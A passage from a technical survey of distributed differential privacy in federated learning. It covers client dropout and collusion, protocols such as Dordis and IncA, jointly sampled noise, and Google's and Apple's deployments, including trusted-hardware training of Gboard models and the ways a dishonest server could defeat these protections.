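The amount of key material that clients exchange doesn't grow with the amount of stored noise. Over 1,000 rounds with 1,000 clients each and vectors of ten million 16-bit numbers, a client sends the server about 35 MB per encrypted vector, 1.74 times the unencrypted size. With 100,000 clients and vectors of 100,000 numbers, it sends 588 KB, or 2.94 times the unencrypted size. Ball and colleagues prove security only for clients that follow the protocol, and they measure communication without training a model. Bienstock and colleagues expect this approach to need less communication but more computation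 than their own.

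## Missing noise: dropout and colluding clients, 2022 to 2026

In distributed differential privacy, each client's share of the noise depends on how many clients are expected to add noise. The actual number can be lower because phones run out of battery or lose their connection, and some clients may be colluding with the server.

### How much noise is left

Suppose n clients each add noise with variance σ²/n. If a client drops out, its share never reaches the sum. If a client colludes with the server, its share is in the sum, but the server can subtract it. Clients are protected only by the h shares that reach the sum and that the adversary doesn't know. Their total variance is hσ²/n, so

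ρ = C²/(2 · hσ²/n) = (n/h) · C²/(2σ²).

In the running example, 1,000 clients produce noise with a standard deviation of 5, and a client that takes part ten times has ρ = 0.2. If 30% of the noise shares are missing in every round, the standard deviation falls to 4.2 and ρ rises to 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. At δ = 10⁻⁶, ε rises from about 3.5 to 4.3 under the 2016 conversion. If another 10% of the clients collude, h is 600, ρ is 0.33 and ε is 4.6.

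Uneven dropout weakens privacy more than steady dropout at the same average rate. Suppose nobody drops out in five of the ten rounds and 60% of clients drop out in the other five, for an average of 30%. Each round without dropout adds 0.02 to ρ and each round with dropout adds 0.05, so the total ρ is 0.35 and ε is 4.7.

The clients and the server can count dropouts and record each round's actual privacy loss. Because they can't count colluders, a designer has to assume a maximum number. The 2017 secure aggregation protocol also limits how much noise dropout can remove, because the server gets no sum unless at least t clients remain. With t = 700 in the example, the privacy loss per round is at most 0.02 · 1,000/700, or about 0.029, if nobody colludes.

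### Stopping early or adding more noise

The system can keep the original noise and stop training when the privacy budget runs out, or every client can add enough noise to cover the worst expected dropout. To tolerate 300 dropouts among 1,000 clients, each client adds noise with variance 25/700 instead of 25/1,000. If nobody drops out, the sum has more noise than necessary, so a better scheme would remove the surplus afterwards.

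| Remedy | Noise variance without dropout | Noise variance with 30% dropout | Participations within ρ = 0.2, without and with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop early | 25 | 17.5 | 10 and 7 |
| Extra noise | 35.7 | 25 | 14 and 10 |
| Extra noise, surplus removed | 25 | 25 | 10 and 10 |

The server could also add the missing noise itself, but a curious server would already have seen the sum without it.

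Jiang, Wang and Chen (2022), in *Taming Client Dropout and Improving Efficiency for Distributed Differential Privacy*, tested how much dropout matters under realistic phone behaviour. They picked 100 users with highly variable availability from a record of 136,000 mobile devices and replayed their behaviour while training an image classifier on CIFAR-10. The server selected 16 of the 100 users in each round. Every round lost at least 20% of the selected clients, and nearly half lost more than 50%.

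The final version, *Dordis* (Jiang, Wang and Chen, 2024), added CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten. The planned ε was 6 in both cases.

| Approach | CIFAR-10: ε | CIFAR-10: accuracy | CIFAR-100: ε | CIFAR-100: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 8.6 | 60.7% | 7.9 | 32.7% |
| Stop early | 6.0 | 41.0% | 6.0 | 26.5% |
| Extra noise for 20% dropout | 7.2 | 60.7% | 6.4 | 30.4% |
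| Extra noise for 50% dropout | 5.1 | 60.3% | 4.6 | 27.5% |
| Extra noise for 80% dropout | 2.3 | 56.3% | 2.1 | 5.9% |

On CIFAR-10, training had to stop after 86 of the planned 150 rounds. Planning for 50% dropout worked well on CIFAR-10 but lowered accuracy by about five percentage points on CIFAR-100. An engineer would therefore need to know both the dropout rate and the model's tolerance for noise before training.

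### Noise in removable pieces

In Dordis, each client adds extra noise in separate components, some of which the server can remove later. Suppose four clients take part, the sum needs noise with variance 1, and up to two clients may drop out. Each client adds three independent noise vectors with variances 1/4, 1/12 and 1/6, for a total variance of 1/2 per client.

| Dropouts | Variance each survivor keeps | Variance in the sum |
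|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/4 | 4 · 1/4 = 1 |
| 1 | 1/4 + 1/12 = 1/3 | 3 · 1/3 = 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 + 1/12 + 1/6 = 1/2 | 2 · 1/2 = 1 |

For n clients and up to k dropouts, the permanent component has variance σ²/n. Each client also adds k removable components, and component j has variance

σ²/(n − j) − σ²/(n − j + 1).

If d clients drop out, the survivors keep the permanent component and the first d removable ones. When the variances of these components are added, the intermediate terms cancel, so each survivor's remaining noise has variance σ²/(n − d), and the combined noise of the n − d survivors has variance exactly σ². Dordis uses Skellam noise, which can be split this way.

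Each client generates every component from its own short random seed. The protocol adds the following steps to secure aggregation:

1. Each client splits the seeds of its removable components into secret shares for the other clients. It never shares the seed of the permanent component.
2. It adds all the components to its update, masks the result and sends it.
3. The server announces whose updates arrived. Besides helping to remove the masks, each survivor sends the seeds of its own surplus components.
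4. If a survivor disappears before sending its seeds, the server collects shares of them from the others in one further exchange.
5. The server regenerates the surplus noise from the seeds and subtracts it from the sum.

An earlier scheme by Baek, Kim and colleagues (2021) had each surviving client send the difference between the noise it should have added and the noise it did add. The client must send this difference as a full vector, because a server given separate seeds could remove all the noise. For a model with 50 million parameters, this adds 119 MB per client. Dordis adds 0.6 MB per client with 100 selected clients and about 5.5 MB with 300, whatever the size of the model. The earlier scheme also can't recover if a client drops out while the noise is being corrected.

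The server's computation is harder to scale because the server has to regenerate k − d model-length noise vectors for each survivor. In the example with 1,000 clients and a tolerance of 300 dropouts, that would be 300,000 vectors in a round without dropout, more than the 210,000 pairwise masks of the 2017 protocol with 300 dropouts. The 2022 preprint mentions an approximate version that reduces computation and communication.

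### Dishonest servers and colluding clients

A dishonest server could report too few dropouts so that clients reveal too many seeds. Suppose the system tolerates 60% dropout and 60% of clients drop out. If the server claims that everyone finished, the survivors reveal the seeds for all their removable noise, and only 40% of the required noise variance remains. Dordis prevents this by having clients sign a message in each round. The server must show the other clients a valid signature from every client it lists as a survivor, and it can't forge one for a client that has dropped out.

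The 2022 preprint assumed that nobody colludes. The 2024 version multiplies every client's noise variance by

t/(t − a),

where t is the secure aggregation threshold and a is the largest number of colluding clients the system should withstand. This is enough because at least t clients must finish, so at most a/t of the noise variance comes from colluders. With t = 700 and a = 10, the variance rises by only 1.4%. Jiang and colleagues prove that an adversary with limited computing power can't obtain a sum with less than the required noise, provided that at most a clients collude and 2t exceeds the number of selected clients plus the number of colluders.

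They justify a small value of a by the size of real populations. Apple has more than two billion active devices, so corrupting 1% of them would mean controlling about 20 million. This argument holds only if the selected clients resemble the population, and a server can prevent that by picking the clients or creating fake ones.

### Accuracy and speed of Dordis

The main experiments used a target ε of 6 and random dropout rates from 0 to 40%. The tasks were handwriting recognition on FEMNIST with 1,000 clients, image classification on CIFAR-10 with 100, and next-word prediction on Reddit comments with 200. At 40% dropout, the usual scheme without correction ended with ε values of 8.3, 8.2 and 8.7 respectively. Dordis stayed at 6 throughout.

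This extra protection reduced accuracy only slightly. The largest loss on the two image tasks was 0.9 percentage points, on CIFAR-10 at 20% dropout. At 40% dropout, Dordis was slightly more accurate than the uncorrected scheme on both tasks (61.5% against 61.4% on FEMNIST, and 64.2% against 63.8% on CIFAR-10). Jiang and colleagues suggest that a little more noise may reduce overfitting, but differences this small could also be due to chance.

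The language results are less informative, because both schemes produced models too poor to show much about how the correction would affect a useful one. The Reddit models had a perplexity above 2,100, equivalent to choosing evenly among more than 2,100 candidates for the next word. The privacy targets were also loose, because δ was one divided by the number of clients. On CIFAR-10 that is 0.01, far above the values that *How to DP-fy ML* recommends.

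Noise removal made a round up to 34% longer when nobody dropped out. At 30% dropout the increase was at most 12%, because there was less surplus noise to remove. In the tests, everyone followed the protocol and clients dropped out only before sending their updates, so the results don't include the overhead of protecting against a dishonest server or recovering the seeds of clients that dropped out later.

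Dordis makes up for the extra time by speeding up aggregation. In the usual protocol, the server waits while clients compute masks, and clients wait while the server removes the masks. Jiang and colleagues found that the network connection could be idle for up to 93% of a round. Dordis divides each update into equal chunks, so clients can mask one chunk while another is in transit and the server is processing a third. More chunks allow more overlap, but each adds overhead and competes for the same processors. Dordis estimates these effects from short test runs and picks the number of chunks with the lowest predicted time.

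The speedup depends on the size of the model. The largest was 2.4 times, with a 20-million-parameter network and 20% dropout, where the average round time fell from 41.0 to 17.4 minutes. With a one-million-parameter network and no dropout, it fell only from 6.0 to 5.8 minutes.

### Averaging without a server

Dordis needs a server that stays online and coordinates recovery. In 2026, Sabater, Ben Mokhtar and Ramon proposed IncA, a protocol for groups without such a server, in *Dropout-Robust Mechanisms for Differentially Private and Fully Decentralized Mean Estimation*. The parties exchange messages directly to estimate the average of their private numbers, which lie between 0 and 1. The method extends to vectors such as model updates.

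Each party i first adds permanent Gaussian noise to its number x_i, giving u_i. Instead of sending u_i at once, it feeds it into the computation in K + 1 pieces over K iterations. It hides the pieces with temporary noise values g₁ to g_K, each of which it cancels one iteration after adding it:

- The initial piece is u_i/(K + 1) + g₁.
- The piece in iteration t, for t below K, is u_i/(K + 1) − g_t + g_{t+1}.
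- The final piece is u_i/(K + 1) − g_K.

For example, if u_i = 0.6, K = 2, g₁ = 3 and g₂ = −1, the pieces are 3.2, −3.8 and 1.2, which add up to 0.6.

In each iteration of the simplest version, a party keeps half of its current value and sends the other half to one randomly chosen party. It then adds what it received and its own next piece to the half it kept. This mixing doesn't change the total, so the average of the final values equals the average of the u_i. The parties can compute that average openly because the permanent noise protects it.

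If the party in the example leaves after two pieces, the sum of those pieces is −0.6 instead of 0.4, so an error of −1 remains. A party has only one uncancelled temporary noise value at any time, so the error is much smaller than if it had added all its temporary noise at the start. A party that goes offline can still cancel its noise if it returns for the last iteration.

A party that leaves permanently also takes the portions of other parties' values that it held. The parties therefore track how much of everyone's input is still in the computation and divide by that amount instead of by n.

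### Error bounds and their conditions

Sabater and colleagues assume that corrupted parties follow the protocol but share everything they see with each other. The adversary knows who sends messages to whom but can't read messages between honest parties. Every message arrives within a known time, so senders notice when a recipient is offline.

If h of the n parties are honest and nobody drops out, the mean squared error can come arbitrarily close to

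2 ln(1.25/δ)/(h·n·ε²).

This is n/h times the squared error of central Gaussian noise, the same factor as in the calculation for secure aggregation. With n = 200, h = 180, ε = 0.2 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the squared error is 0.0163 for IncA, 0.0147 for central noise and 2.9 for local noise. The typical error, its square root, is about 0.13 for IncA and 1.7 for local noise. Local noise would be useless here because the numbers lie between 0 and 1.

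With dropout, let w be the total fraction of input that honest parties manage to feed in. It equals h if they all finish. The variance of each party's permanent noise must exceed

(h − 1) · 2 ln(1.25/δ)/((w − 1)²ε²).

If the 180 honest parties feed in 90% of their input on average, w is 162 and they need about 24% more noise variance than without dropout. But they have to choose this noise before they know who will drop out, so IncA still relies on an estimate of the dropout rate.

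These bounds require enough messages that the adversary can't see. A chain of such messages between every pair of honest parties is sufficient. Parties should change partners often, because the proof no longer applies if they always use the same ones and the adversary sees every message from two honest parties. In simulations without dropout, with 5,000 parties, half of them corrupt, slightly more than 15 messages per party met the conditions in all 100,000 runs.

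The temporary noise must also be large enough, but no explicit formula gives the required amount. In the dropout experiments, Sabater and colleagues calculated it for 1,000 simulated runs and used the highest value. This is reasonable for comparing accuracy, but a real run could have a pattern of messages and dropouts that requires more noise. They leave an explicit bound, and the probability that random partners meet the conditions, to future work.

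Experiments compared IncA with two decentralized methods, GOPA and CorDP-DME, in which pairs of parties add noise that cancels between them. With 200 parties, 10% of them corrupt, and between 5% and 20% dropping out permanently, IncA had the smallest error in every test. GOPA came close only when a single party dropped out during GOPA's repair phase.

Secure aggregation with a server was more accurate than IncA at every dropout rate tested. It also sent less data for vectors of more than about 100 numbers, but IncA was faster for vectors of fewer than about 100,000 numbers. Secure aggregation is therefore the better choice for federated learning with a reliable server and millions of parameters. IncA is more useful for short vectors in groups without a server. Sabater and colleagues have not yet tested it for training a model.

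### One noise value that nobody knows

In all these schemes, each party knows its own noise and can reveal it. With secure multi-party computation, several parties instead compute on secret shares, so they can jointly draw one noise value, add it to a total and reveal only the result. No party knows any part of the noise, so colluders cannot subtract any of it.

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Revisiting Continuous Noise Sampling for Multi-Party Differential Privacy*, found a serious flaw in six published designs of this kind. These designs draw noise of a standard size and multiply it by a public scale factor. Computers store the noise with a limited number of digits, so the multiplication leaves gaps between the possible values. For example, if the noise is a whole number and the factor is 3, the scaled noise is always a multiple of 3. Adding it to 100 or to 101 then gives two sets of answers that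 never overlap, however large the noise. The problem resembles the one with fractional weights in the distributed matrix mechanism.

Fu and Wang tested two of the designs, one for data analysis and one for federated learning. When the factor was 2 or more, they could almost always tell which of two neighbouring datasets had produced the output. Neither system's public code contained the noise sampler from its paper, so they built the samplers from the papers' descriptions.

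Rounding the total to the same coarse grid as the noise would close the gaps but lose precision. Drawing the noise with more digits would keep the precision but make an already slow calculation slower. Neither change is enough for a complete privacy proof, because the designs also approximate functions such as the logarithm.

Fu and Wang instead draw whole-number noise directly at its final size, measured in steps of the grid. For the discrete version of Laplace noise, they begin with a random number whose binary digits are independent. The digit worth 2^i is 1 with probability

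1/(1 + e^(2^i/b)),

where b is the noise scale in grid steps. With b = 5, the ones digit is 1 with probability 45% and the eights digit with probability 17%. The parties toss a biased coin for each digit, with each party holding only a share of the outcome, and then draw a secret sign. For Gaussian noise, they draw several Laplace candidates and secretly select one by a further random test. They always draw the same number of candidates, because a variable number would reveal information through the running time.

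The method is secure even if all parties but one pool what they know, as long as everyone follows the protocol. But each secret is split among all the parties, so the computation can't finish if one disappears. The method therefore suits a few permanent servers better than phones.

### Sixteen parties and the price of joint noise

Fu and Wang compared joint noise with separately added shares by training a model on MNIST with 16 parties. If only h parties are honest, their shares alone must supply the full noise, so the total variance has to be 16/h times the central value. It is twice the central value with eight honest parties and 16 times with only one, which is the same as under local differential privacy.

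Joint noise matched the accuracy of central noise at every privacy level. With separate shares, accuracy fell as the number of honest parties decreased. With only one honest party, the model was unusable at every finite ε tested.

Generating noise jointly takes a lot of time and communication, although tossing all the coins in parallel has made it much faster. In a test with 16 parties and simulated internet delays, one Gaussian value took an average of 0.24 seconds and 15.1 MB of communication. A method by Franzese and colleagues, which looks up values in a secret table, took 0.25 seconds and 11.6 MB. At 0.24 seconds and 15.1 MB per value, a small network with 26,010 parameters would need about 1.7 hours and 393 GB for the noise in a single round. Two servers on a fast local network would need 44 seconds and 3.4 GB for the same noise.

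Joint noise is therefore most attractive for a few well-connected institutions or servers that can't count on most of the others being honest. If 1% of thousands of phones collude, enlarging each phone's separate noise share to compensate raises the noise variance by only about 1%, so drawing the noise jointly would gain almost nothing.

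## Deployment on phones, malicious servers and trusted hardware, 2023 to 2026

Smart Text Selection is an Android feature that guesses which text a user wants to copy, so tapping one word of an address selects the whole address. Hartmann and Kairouz (2023) describe in *Distributed differential privacy for federated learning* how Google trained the feature's models with noise added by the phones. They call this the first deployed federated system with a formal guarantee against an honest-but-curious server.

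### Text selection on Android

Google first trained the text selection feature on web pages whose markup labels addresses and phone numbers. The text people type is less neatly formatted, so in 2021 Google switched to federated learning, using the corrections users make when the suggested selection is wrong. Hartmann (2021), in *Predicting Text Selections with Federated Learning*, reported typical accuracy gains of 5% to 7% for selections of several words and 8% to 20% for addresses, depending on the language. Secure aggregation hid individual updates, but the phones added no noise.

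In the 2023 version, each phone clips, rotates and rounds its update and adds integer noise, as in the discrete Gaussian and Skellam mechanisms, before secure aggregation. The phone processes training metrics, such as the model's accuracy on that phone, in the same way, and the privacy guarantee covers them too.

The phones send only 12 bits per parameter, so the rounding scale matters a great deal. The best scale depends on the size of the summed updates, which engineers can't know in advance, so the system adjusts the scale during training. Hartmann and Kairouz matched the accuracy of central differential privacy in benchmarks and in production.

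However, they chose the noise to preserve the model's quality, and the resulting ε is in the hundreds. Suppose ε is 200 at δ = 10⁻⁶ and a phone takes part ten times. The 2016 conversion then gives a ρ of about 119, which corresponds to a noise multiplier of only 0.2. One phone can shift the sum by five standard deviations of the noise, so an attacker who knew all the other updates could detect that phone's contribution in a single round.

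In their 2024 retrospective, *Federated Learning in Practice*, Daly, Eichner and other Google researchers say the noise is too small for a meaningful formal guarantee. Google's system can't select phones at random, so it gets no amplification by sampling. Gboard's language models have much smaller values of ρ, but the server adds the noise for those models.

### What planted examples can show

Because the proved bound was weak, Hartmann and Kairouz also measured memorization with Secret Sharer, a test Carlini and colleagues published in 2019. Testers plant made-up examples, called canaries, in the training data. After training, they compare how well the model predicts a canary with how well it predicts other random sequences of the same form. If a canary ranks first among a million candidates, the model has clearly learned something about it. If the model learned nothing about the canary,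 its rank is random, about 500,000 on average.

Even small amounts of noise more than doubled the rank of the relevant canaries compared with control runs, in which the phones sent updates through secure aggregation without noise. Hartmann and Kairouz don't give the ranks, which makes the result hard to interpret. A canary that moves from rank 10 to rank 20 is still easy to pick out, whereas one that moves from 200,000 to 400,000 is almost indistinguishable from the other candidates. Carlini and colleagues measure memorization as log₂(number of candidates / rank), so each doubling of the rank removes one bit.

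Hartmann had used Secret Sharer in 2021 and found that the model, then trained without noise, was not memorizing sensitive information. If noise could still double the canaries' ranks two years later, the earlier result probably did not rule out some memorization, although the two tests may have used different canaries.

A more basic limitation is that the test is run on the finished model. The noise on the phones is supposed to protect them from the server, which sees the noisy sum from every round. An attack on those sums, like the one by Ngo and colleagues, would be more relevant.

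Hartmann and Kairouz argue that any finite ε is still an improvement, because engineers can then quantify further progress and because even a large ε can make training data much harder to reconstruct. They planned to use more noise in future. Their claim about reconstruction is plausible, because reconstructing an unknown update is much harder than telling two known candidates apart, so noise too weak to hide which candidate was used may well prevent reconstruction. But the evidence for this comes from particular attacks, so a better attack could overturn it.

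### How a dishonest server gets around the noise

All of this assumes that the server follows the protocol. Hartmann and Kairouz write that a malicious server might get around the guarantee by manipulating the exchange of public keys or by adding enough fake clients that contribute no noise.

If a phone can't check who owns the keys the server passes on, the server can substitute its own. The phone then shares its masks with the server instead of other phones, and the server can remove them from the phone's update.

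A server can use fake clients to isolate one phone's update without interfering with the cryptography. It fills a round with one real phone and 999 simulated ones, then subtracts the simulated updates from the sum. The real phone's update is then protected only by its own share of the noise, so in the running example ε for that round rises from 1.07 to 53. Requiring a minimum number of participants doesn't help, because the fake clients count towards it. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) points out that the server could also favour real phones it has already compromised.

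In a third attack, which *Armadillo* (2025) cites from earlier work, a malicious server gets around secure aggregation by sending different models to different clients. If the model sent to the other clients makes their updates predictable, the sum exposes the target's update. Noise from the phones does help here, since real phones clip and add noise whichever model they receive. In *Armadillo*'s secure aggregation protocol, clients also send a hash of the model to a group of helpers, who exclude any client whose hash differs from the majority's.

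### Checking inputs and identities

Several protocols make clients show that their inputs are valid without revealing them. In *NOMAI* (2026), committees check every gradient against a rule, such as a maximum length, before adding it to the total. If the rejection rate exceeds the expected share of corrupt clients, the server stops. *Armadillo* cites an experiment on clients that enlarge their updates to plant hidden behaviour in the model. Limiting the size of updates to the 90th percentile of honest ones stopped almost all of these attacks, though more sophisticated attacks stay within the limit.

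These checks protect the model but do little for the other clients' privacy, because a fake client that sends only zeros satisfies any limit on length.

A useful proof would also have to cover the noise. *VDDP* (Sun and He, 2025) addresses servers that draw noise from the wrong distribution while appearing to follow the protocol. It lets an outside verifier check the sampling, and its proofs for discrete Laplace noise are 50 to 4,000,000 times faster to produce than earlier ones. However, noise protects a phone only if the attacker doesn't know its value, and a fake client could draw its noise correctly, prove that it did so, and then reveal the value to the server.

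A more direct defence is a certified list of clients' public keys, which stops the server from substituting keys and limits it to the fake clients it can get onto the list. But someone has to maintain the list and decide which devices are genuine. For Android phones, the obvious candidate is Google, which may also run the server. In 2024, Daly and colleagues still considered a scalable defence against fake clients an open problem, particularly for cryptographic secure aggregation.

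### Two servers and anonymous uploads

At Apple, Talwar, McMillan and colleagues (2023), in *Samplable Anonymous Aggregation for Private Federated Data Analysis*, proposed dividing the server's role between two operators who don't collude. A round works as follows:

1. Each device downloads a public recipe, which specifies the computation, the probability q of taking part and the minimum number B of contributions.
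2. The device decides at random whether to take part. If it does, it clips its update and adds Gaussian noise with variance σ²/B.
3. It splits the result into two shares, a random number r and the update minus r, both modulo a prime. It encrypts one share for each server.
4. It sends the shares through relays that hide its identity.
5. Each server adds up its shares. The servers combine their totals only if at least B devices have contributed.

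Each device sends a single message, so nobody has to repair masks when a phone goes offline. Devices can also attach proofs that their contributions are valid.

Anonymity makes fake clients harder to detect, so each contribution needs a token that shows it comes from a genuine device without showing which one. Two parties are involved in issuing these tokens. One checks the device and limits how many tokens it gets, but doesn't learn their purpose. The other issues tokens for a particular purpose without learning who receives them. Devices collect tokens at random times beforehand, so the time of issue doesn't reveal which device made a contribution.

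The relays also allow amplification by sampling, which is normally ruled out because the server knows who took part. The relays hide this from the server, and each device decides at random whether to take part. In an example with σ = 5.1, q = 2% and 2,500 rounds, Talwar and colleagues obtain a total ε of 0.8 at δ = 10⁻⁸, compared with more than 100 without amplification.

That comparison overstates the benefit because the larger figure assumes every device takes part in all 2,500 rounds. A device takes part in 50 on average, which gives ρ = 50/(2 · 5.1²) = 0.96, or ε of about 9.4. Reducing ε from 9.4 to 0.8 is still a large improvement.

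The proof holds even if an attacker controls one of the two servers and up to half of the contributing devices. If half the devices are corrupt, only half the noise variance remains, which raises ε by a factor of about √2. The servers can roughly enforce the limit on corrupt devices by rejecting batches that arrive at more than twice the expected rate. If the relays fail, the amplification disappears but the guarantee from the summed noise remains. If the two servers collude, they can read every lightly noised update but can't tell who sent it.

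It therefore matters a great deal who runs the servers. Talwar and colleagues suggest that even two departments of one company would remove a single point of failure, but they regard separate organisations as much stronger. In an earlier system, which Apple and Google used for pandemic statistics, different organisations ran the servers and processed over 22 billion device contributions in little more than a year. Talwar and colleagues' design doesn't support correlated noise, which they consider incompatible with adding noise on the devices. Bienstock and colleagues and Ball and colleagues later found ways to combine the two, but their methods require selected groups of clients that are mostly honest.

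### Why trusted hardware still needs a memory

In a trusted execution environment (TEE), the processor isolates a program from the machine's operator and signs a report containing a hash of the program's code. A phone can check that the signature comes from genuine hardware and that the hash matches a published program before it encrypts any data for that program. If the program adds all the noise, fake clients can't reduce it. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) presents TEEs as a response to the fragility and overhead of cryptographic distributed privacy.

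Correlated noise complicates this because the program has to store information about earlier noise. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (Takagi and Hasegawa, 2025) shows how a dishonest server could exploit that stored information. Suppose the TEE saves its state in encrypted form so that it can continue after a crash, and the next noise value will be 4.7. The server runs the round with Alice's phone and fake clients that send zeros, and gets 5.3. It then starts a second copy of the program from the same saved state, with only fake clients, and gets 4.7. The difference, 0.6, is Alice's contribution.

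If the TEE never saves its state, a crash ends the training run. A dishonest server can pretend the TEE has crashed and start again with the phones while secretly finishing the old run with fake clients. The old run's later outputs contain parts of the earlier noise, so they reveal more about updates that real phones sent before the supposed crash. The privacy accounting would have to count the entire abandoned run toward the phones' privacy loss.

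### Phones as auditors

Takagi and Hasegawa let the TEE save its state but have phones check that nobody uses the same state twice. After each round, the TEE signs a record that contains a hash of the previous record, so the records form a chain. Before the next round, a group of phones must approve the latest record. The TEE picks these phones at random, which prevents the server from choosing its own fake clients. An honest phone checks the TEE's report and signs a given record only once.

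For example, suppose there are nine auditors and six must sign. To run the same round twice, the server needs 12 signatures. Honest auditors sign each round only once, so at least three of the nine would have to be corrupt and sign twice. A higher threshold makes cheating harder but also makes dropouts more likely to block a round.

With ten million clients and 10,000 rounds, 129 auditors per round are enough if 10% of clients are corrupt and 10% of available clients drop out. The chance of a successful attack during the whole run is then at most 10⁻⁸, and so is the chance that dropouts halt the run. The run needs 1.29 million audits in total, so most phones would never perform one. More auditors are needed when few phones are available, because the server can then offer a pool with a larger share of corrupt phones.

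An audit message is about 5 KB and the reply is 64 bytes, regardless of model size. The trusted code has about 700 lines, excluding libraries and the aggregation itself, compared with 2,300 for Nimble, an existing system for protecting TEEs against reused states.

A successful attack could reveal everything, so its probability adds to δ. Gboard's models use δ = 10⁻¹⁰, so they would need more auditors than the example does. The guarantee also depends on a trusted service certifying that the share of corrupt clients is no higher than assumed, which again requires keeping fake clients off the list. Takagi and Hasegawa's proof does not cover attacks on the hardware itself.

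### Training Gboard on encrypted uploads

*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the TEE system that Google now uses for Gboard models. Unlike in the original idea of federated learning, phones upload their training data, but the data are encrypted and the server's operator has no key. Google's researchers had prepared for this in 2024 with a new definition of federated learning, which requires that clients control what happens to their data but lets the data leave the device.

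The system works as follows:

1. A key service, which itself runs in TEEs, publishes an encryption key. The phone checks that the service's software appears in a public log.
2. The phone also checks that the log contains an access policy, which includes the complete training program and hashes of the software that will run it.
3. The phone encrypts its data under that policy and uploads them once.
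4. When enough uploads have arrived, the key service gives the decryption keys to a TEE that runs exactly this program.
5. That TEE distributes the work among other TEEs. It releases models only after the program has added noise.

Anyone can read the program in the log and check how it limits the privacy loss. Some settings and a company's own code for processing each user's data can stay secret, as long as the public part of the program guarantees privacy whatever they contain.

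The key service also prevents the server from reusing an old state. Several TEEs keep copies of the current state and the decryption keys in memory. An operator who restarts them all to erase the state also destroys the keys, so the old uploads become unreadable. An accidental failure of the whole group has the same effect, so it doesn't compromise privacy, but phones would have to upload the training data again.

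After a smaller failure, the program can resume from a recent state. In an example from the 2026 paper, a program releases a model every ten rounds and fails during round 206. It may resume from the state after any of rounds 200 to 205, but not from an earlier one, because it could then release the model for round 200 again with different noise. An observer could average the two releases to reduce the noise.

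A published program can still leak private data, sometimes through subtle mistakes. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the analytics system on which the training system builds. Suppose the program sets the noise level from the 83rd percentile of the number of categories per upload, and the operator wants to know whether Alice's upload has one category or two. The operator adds 82 fake uploads with one category and 17 with two. When the 100 uploads are sorted by number of categories, Alice's is the 83rd, so the noise level reveals how many categories hers has. Google's program therefore estimates the percentile with differential privacy, on a separate random sample of the uploads.

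### Results with Gboard models

Collecting the data before training lets many more phones contribute. For a Japanese language model, the old system selected phones during training, which ran for 3,000 rounds over 38 days. Of the 35.5 million phones available at some point, 8.5 million contributed, 20.5 million never received a task, and 6.5 million received one but never finished it. The new system collected data from 17.8 million phones in about six days and used all of them.

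It can also schedule each phone's participations as far apart as possible, which matters for correlated noise. The following figures are for an English model with 6,500 phones per round, after 5,000 rounds:

| | Old system | TEE system |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum participations per phone | 8 | 3 |
| Minimum rounds between participations | 561 | 1,822 |
| Noise multiplier needed for ρ = 0.232 | 9.54 | 5.16 |

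In a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group, an English model from the new system had ρ = 0.215, and the existing production model had ρ = 0.641 after adjustment for the same type of noise. Typing speed and the share of words that users modified were about the same for both models. At δ = 10⁻¹⁰, the 2016 conversion gives ε of about 4.7 for the new model and 8.3 for the old one, so the threefold reduction in ρ reduces ε by less than half. Training the new model took three weeks instead of two months.

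The gain comes from better scheduling, which a trusted server with all the data could achieve without special hardware. TEEs allow the same scheduling without giving the operator access to the data.

The operator can still see which encrypted uploads the program uses in each round. Daly and colleagues suggest hiding this by shuffling the uploads or fetching more than the program needs. Amplification by sampling would then lower the privacy loss without adding more noise.

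### Noise on phones or noise in hardware

These designs also differ in what an attacker gets if their trust assumptions fail:

| Design | Whom the phones trust | What a failure can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Secure aggregation with device noise | a server that follows the protocol, and enough other phones | an update with a small share of the noise |
| Talwar and colleagues' two servers | one of the two servers, and at least half of the contributing devices | an update with a small share of the noise |
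| Takagi and Hasegawa's audited TEE | the hardware, and the certified client list | an update without noise |
| Google's TEE training | the hardware, and the published software | the training data |

The best argument for adding noise on the phones is that it needs no special server hardware. Google's TEE system runs on AMD and Intel processors, and Cheu and colleagues assume that the manufacturer is independent of the operator and doesn't collude with it. The system also doesn't fully protect against side channels, such as the length of encrypted data or a program's running time or memory access pattern. An operator with physical control of the machines is well placed to observe these. The system deletes expired keys only on a best-effort basis, because the TEEs have no reliable clock.

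Noise added on devices has given weak protection where Google used it to train models. Smart Text Selection's privacy guarantee had an ε in the hundreds and depended on an honest server. Trusted execution environments (TEEs) make correlated noise practical, and phones only have to prepare and upload their data once, without computing gradients or staying connected while other phones finish.

By 2026, the TEE system had trained models of up to 10 million parameters, still within the practical limit of 10 to 20 million that Daly and colleagues gave in 2024 for training on phones. Training much larger models may require graphics processors inside the trusted environment and faster communication between machines. Google already runs a language model with four billion parameters in TEEs, but only to classify text, which takes far less computation than training.

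Papaya, Meta's federated learning system, combines the two approaches. It computes updates on the phones and uses TEEs only to add them up, so the training data never leave the device. Phones in such a system could also add a share of the noise before uploading, which would leave some protection if the hardware failed. But for that share to give useful protection on its own, it would have to be much larger than in distributed differential privacy, and accuracy would fall accordingly.

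### What is in production

As of late 2026, Google uses trusted execution environments (TEEs) to train Gboard models. When *How to DP-fy Your Data* appeared in December 2025, Google had already used TEEs to discover new words for Gboard, but the paper still called model training a "highly promising frontier". Cheu and colleagues also report production use in Google's Recorder app, where a language model in a TEE sorts transcripts by topic and the operator sees only noisy totals.

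Daly and colleagues place both secure aggregation with distributed noise and Willow in the older training system. Willow is a protocol by Bell-Clark and colleagues in which each client sends one message. It isn't clear whether Smart Text Selection has also moved to trusted execution environments (TEEs).

Google has also kept working on cryptographic aggregation. Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* describes a one-message protocol for SafetyCore, an Android system service. Small committees of phones help the server decrypt only the total, which includes noise for differential privacy. The system computes statistics, which usually involve far fewer numbers than a model update.

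Apple still trains models on users' devices. *Private Federated Learning In Real World Application* (Ji, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, 2025) describes a model for selecting apps that learns there and sends only its updates to a server for private aggregation.
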